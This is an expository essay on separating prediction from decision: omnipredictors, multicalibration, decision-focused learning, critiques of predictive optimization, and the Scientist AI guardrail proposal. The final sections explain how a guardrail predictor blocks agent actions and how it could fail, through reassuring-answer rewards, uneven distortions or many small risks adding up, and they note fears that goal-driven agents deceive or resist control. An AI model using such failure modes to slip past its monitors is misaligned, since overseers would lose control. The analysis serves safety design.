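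A model can lose distinctions between cases even when no norm constrains it. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the chance of an event is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A linear model built for a 50% threshold can score cases by x₁ − x₂, because the chance exceeds 50% exactly when that score is positive. But the cases (0.1, 0.4) and (0.7, 1.0) both score −0.3, although their chances are 20% and 41%. Platt scaling uses only the score, so it must give both cases the same probability. A user with a 30% threshold needs to treat them differently but can't tell them apart from the model's output.

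### One predictor for many decisions

Gopalan and colleagues propose training a single predictor that keeps the distinctions later users will need. They call it an omnipredictor and define it relative to a family of losses and a comparison set C of simpler rules. For every loss in the family, a user must be able to turn the omnipredictor's forecasts into actions that do almost as well as the best rule in C for that loss. The user can pick the loss after training.

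They build omnipredictors through multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. In their version, every rule in C must have close to zero covariance with the outcome among cases with the same forecast. Roughly, once a user knows the forecast, the rules in C barely help predict the outcome.

The argument from there to good decisions has three steps. It concerns all the cases with forecast v and any rule c in C.

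1. Split these cases by outcome, and within each part replace c's varying actions by their average. If the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards as the action changes, this cannot raise the average loss.
2. Because c has almost no covariance with the outcome, the two averages are nearly equal. One constant action therefore does about as well, provided that small changes in the action cause only small changes in the loss.
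3. The user's formula picks the best constant action for v, so it does at least as well as c, apart from a small error.

The losses from misses and false alarms satisfy both conditions if the action is a probability of blocking. Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration is not always enough when the loss is not convex. Training also requires a method that can find a rule slightly better than guessing whenever C contains a fairly good one. The choice of C also limits the guarantee, because an omnipredictor may miss a pattern that every rule in C misses.

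Balakrishnan and colleagues extend the idea to users who care about different subgroups as well as different losses, and they cover many non-convex losses. Their guarantee is weaker for small groups. In a group that makes up 1% of the population, it allows ten times as much error as in the whole population.

Multicalibration needs a lot of data. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) report that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples for multicalibration and 1/ε² for omniprediction by a more direct route. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration and four times as much for omniprediction. Adding subgroups takes much less extra data, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of their number. Earlier methods reached the best rate for multicalibration only by partly randomizing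 their forecasts, so two identical people could get different numbers. Noarov and Roth reach the same rate without randomizing the forecasts.

Checking the result can also be hard. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a model's multicalibration error can be NP-hard even when finding the best rule in C is quick. No fast general method is known for NP-hard problems.

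Multicalibration has nevertheless worked at scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. Developers list features, such as age and country, instead of defining every subgroup. Decision trees then find regions where the forecasts are off and correct them, over several rounds, until the error on separate data stops falling. The method beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live tests and improved expected calibration error on 86% of more than 120 other models. Most of the researchers work at Meta. The results measure forecast quality, not how well one model works for users with different losses.

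### Adding constraints after training

A hospital that wants to minimise costs may also have a limited budget or have to treat two groups equally. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) shows that one predictor can serve such problems even if people choose the loss and the constraints after training. Developers must know in advance which subpopulations the constraints will involve. The user then solves the constrained problem as if the forecasts were the true probabilities.

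Each decision now depends on the forecasts for other patients. If the hospital can afford 300 treatments, whether a patient with a 30% risk gets one depends on how many others have a higher risk. A fixed threshold can't guarantee that the hospital stays within its budget.

The forecasts must also be calibrated within each group. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients and wants those who would have complications without preventive treatment to be equally likely to receive it in either group. In each group, half the patients have a 40% forecast risk of complications and half have a 10% risk, and the hospital treats everyone with a 40% forecast. It expects 250 patients in each group to have complications without treatment, and it expects to treat 200 of them, or 80%.

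| | Complications at a 40% forecast | Complications at a 10% forecast | Patients at stake whom the hospital treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 5% | 250 of 275 (91%) |
| Group B | 30% | 15% | 150 of 225 (67%) |

The forecasts are calibrated over both groups together because the errors cancel out, but the plan still misses its fairness target badly. If the forecasts had been calibrated within each group, the hospital would have seen the gap beforehand and could have changed whom it treats.

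This supports the 2018 argument that a preference for equity should change how people use an estimate, not the estimate itself. A later summary, *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), warns that constraints added during training may discard useful information. The hospital most needs accurate forecasts when it wants a different outcome from the one it would get without the rule.

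### Training the predictor for the decision

Decision-focused learning takes the opposite approach and trains the predictor to produce good decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, consider problems such as choosing a delivery route from predicted travel times. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the predicted costs and w\*(·) the choice that is best for a given set of costs. Their loss is

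c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c),

the true cost of the choice that the prediction leads to, minus the cost of the best choice. A wrong prediction that leads to the right choice carries no penalty.

The two goals can conflict when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example with two routes, one with a fixed cost and one whose cost depends on x, a measure of conditions such as the weather. The straight line that best fits the data crosses the fixed cost at about x = 4, but the right place to switch routes is near x = 1. A line that fits much worse crosses at the right place.

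The same thing can happen with forecasts of harm. Take four equally common levels of severity, and two straight-line models for a system with a 20% threshold:

| Severity | True risk | Best-fitting line | Line chosen for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% | 22% |
| 2 | 28% | 26% | 34% |
| 3 | 31% | 35% | 46% |

The best-fitting line wrongly allows actions of severity 1. The other line gets all four decisions right, although its mean squared error is almost three times as large. But another user with a 40% threshold would wrongly block actions of severity 3, because that line puts their risk at 46%. A model flexible enough to learn four separate risks would serve both users.

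Elmachtoub and Grigas found in simulations that their method helped more as the model matched reality less closely. They attribute this to "better" wrong predictions, which lead the planner to near-optimal choices. On a shortest-path problem, a linear model trained this way beat a random forest, which is much more flexible. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for transport problems. A method trained on its own final decision rule predicted costs less accurately than another method but made better decisions when the true costs were nonlinear.

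The advantage can reverse when the model is good. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and Zhang, 2023) proves that estimating first and deciding afterwards gives better results if the truth is among the models that training can choose from and there are enough data. This holds for the whole distribution of regret (how far a decision falls short of the best one), not just its average. Liu explains that a decision loss discards much of the information in the data. In the route example, most of the information it uses comes from observations near the switching point.

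For models between these extremes, *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) finds that decision-focused training does better when the model is wrong, while the separate approach can do better when it is nearly right. If the model is badly wrong, it may be best to do without one and choose whatever action would have worked best on past data, which beats both approaches in that case, according to *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025).

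Unlike a reward for low forecasts of harm, the loss in decision-focused training can be a proper scoring rule. In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) point out that this holds if the user always takes the best action for the stated forecast. But the loss doesn't enforce calibration. If the true risk is 30% and the user acts at 20% or above, forecasts of 21%, 30% and 99% all lead to the same action and so have the same expected loss. Adding a Brier term would make 30% the only forecast that minimizes expected loss.

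Shahroudi and colleagues also describe weighted scores, which remain proper while counting errors more heavily in the range that matters to the user. They note that training for one use is unsuitable when developers can't foresee all the uses, as in weather forecasting. A company with one routing problem and a crude model, however, has good reason to train for the decision.

### Choosing what to predict

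All these methods take the target as given. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object that choosing the target is a value judgment. They define "predictive optimization" as systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. People still decide what to predict and what to do with the prediction, even though the focus on accuracy makes such systems appear to take politics out of policy.

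In their example, a fictional state replaces the minimum driving age with a forecast of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents are rare, so the developers predict speeding violations instead. Wealth and neighbourhood predict risk, so poorer applicants are refused more often, and some families move house to improve their scores. Perfect calibration for speeding violations would not establish whether speeding is the right measure of danger, or whether a teenager's address should affect the right to drive.

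The health-care tool that predicted costs instead of illness raises the same issue. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that cost may have been the right target for the hospitals and insurers, which aimed to make a profit, but the wrong one for society.

Wang and colleagues also doubt that a forecast is usually enough to make a decision. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so a walker needs only a rain forecast. They say they found no other problem in their analysis where a forecast was enough. Suppose treatment would lower one patient's risk from 50% to 48% and another's from 30% to 10%. A hospital that treats the patient with the higher risk prevents far less harm, even if both forecasts are right. The threshold derived above avoids this problem only by assuming that blocking an action removes all its risk. In general, the hospital needs a forecast for each option, and past records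 may not show what would have happened under the option nobody chose.

"Against Predictive Optimization" reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages and picks out eight consequential applications, including COMPAS. It finds at least partial evidence for each of seven objections in all eight, and concludes that developers should have to justify such systems before using them. Eight cases selected for their importance can't show that every application fails. The argument also gives no reason to alter a forecast once people have settled on a target. If the state understated some applicants' accident risk, its target would still be questionable and its numbers would now be wrong too.

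### Limits on what a predictor may publish

A predictor's answers to the public also affect the world. An accurate estimate of which doors in a building are easiest to force helps both the owner and a burglar. The developer controls no later decision, so a rule against giving the burglar that information has to apply to the predictor's output.

The developer can change the estimate or withhold it. A false estimate misleads the owner, who may strengthen the wrong door. Withholding the estimate leaves the owner without information but doesn't mislead them.

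Withholding some forecasts can still disturb the calibration of the rest. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to many events, half of them political. The political events happen 40% of the time and the others 20%. If the system withholds its political forecasts, the published forecasts of 30% come true only 20% of the time. A model calibrated within each subject doesn't have this problem, which is another use for multicalibration.

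### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base an AI safety proposal on separating prediction from decision. They fear that AI agents trained to pursue goals will deceive people or resist control, so they propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and only explains observations and answers questions. One part of it generates theories about the world, and another uses those theories to estimate probabilities.

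The Scientist AI could help scientists directly or act as a guardrail for an AI agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action would violate a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of it. If the chance exceeds a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. People set the threshold according to how much risk they will accept.

The guardrail becomes stricter when the estimate is uncertain. With a threshold of 1%, for example, it might block an action whose estimated risk is 0.7% if the plausible range runs up to 2%. The cost calculation doesn't require this margin when forecasts are calibrated, but the margin protects against errors from limited training. Adding it to the decision rule, rather than inflating the forecast, keeps it where people can see it.

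Questions need a check, just as actions do. A second copy of the Scientist AI can estimate whether publishing an answer would cause harm, and the system withholds the answer if necessary. The second copy never changes the first copy's prediction. The guardrail also rejects questions with nearly impossible premises, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined and the system could give any answer.

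### The 2026 version

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues makes the separation more precise by training the predictor on statements that distinguish facts from claims. For example, the sentence "torture is wrong" is recorded as something a certain person said. The predictor can therefore learn what people value without treating their values as evidence about what will happen. People define the harmful event H, and their definition affects the guardrail but not the probabilities that training aims for.

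The new guardrail compares two forecasts of H, one if the system releases an answer and one if it withholds the answer. If the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), are at least α higher in the first forecast, the system withholds the answer.

This means the guardrail is unaffected by the uniform shift that turned 20% into 40%. Suppose the true chance of harm is 5% if the system releases an answer and 2% if it doesn't. Releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by 0.95. Dividing all odds of harm by e changes the forecasts to 1.9% and 0.7%, but the increase is still 0.95. A fixed threshold of 3% would block the answer before the distortion and release it afterwards.

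An uneven distortion still affects the comparison. If training lowered the forecast only for released answers, the system would compare 1.9% for releasing the answer with 2% for silence, and would rate release as slightly safer.

A rule based on log-odds also departs from a calculation of expected harm. With α = 1, the system withholds an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.001% to 0.01%, because the log-odds rise by 2.3. It releases one that raises the chance from 20% to 40%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.98. Such a rule may suit a catastrophe whose chance should always be tiny, but for ordinary harms the second answer adds far more expected harm.

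The paper's main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk of H too much despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm on many related questions in a coordinated way. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

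These arguments do not rest on measurements. The inequality follows easily once C is finite, but its significance depends on how large C and R are. Rewarding reassuring answers could undermine the argument, because it would lower many estimates of harm together and so create the coordination that is otherwise unlikely. Safety, as well as accuracy, is therefore a reason to keep such rewards out of training under this proposal.

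The objections from decision-focused learning are weaker here because the design already partly accounts for them. Bengio and colleagues require training to give enough weight to questions about safety. This focuses training on the forecasts that matter most for the guardrail without changing which forecasts are correct.

The objection about targets still applies, because Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and leave it open. If the designers forget a kind of harm, the guardrail will not check for it, however accurate the predictor is. Bengio and colleagues also assume that silence is the cautious choice, which is false when people need a warning.

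Many small risks could also add up. If twenty answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.1, each passes a guardrail with α = 0.2, but together they could multiply the odds by about 7.4. The paper sets a separate limit for the whole series of answers and must assume an ideal predictor would stay within it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several such predictors. Some of what the predictor has learned might not be expressible in words, a problem that the design only partly addresses. The requirement that training ignore the consequences of predictions is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but the search could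 not prove it.

*AI Safety* (2026) supports the design as one part of a larger system and recommends adding controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor. For example, if an AI agent proposes a software patch, engineers could ask the predictor about its risks and also test the patch separately. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous patches would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but more if both relied on the same faulty data.
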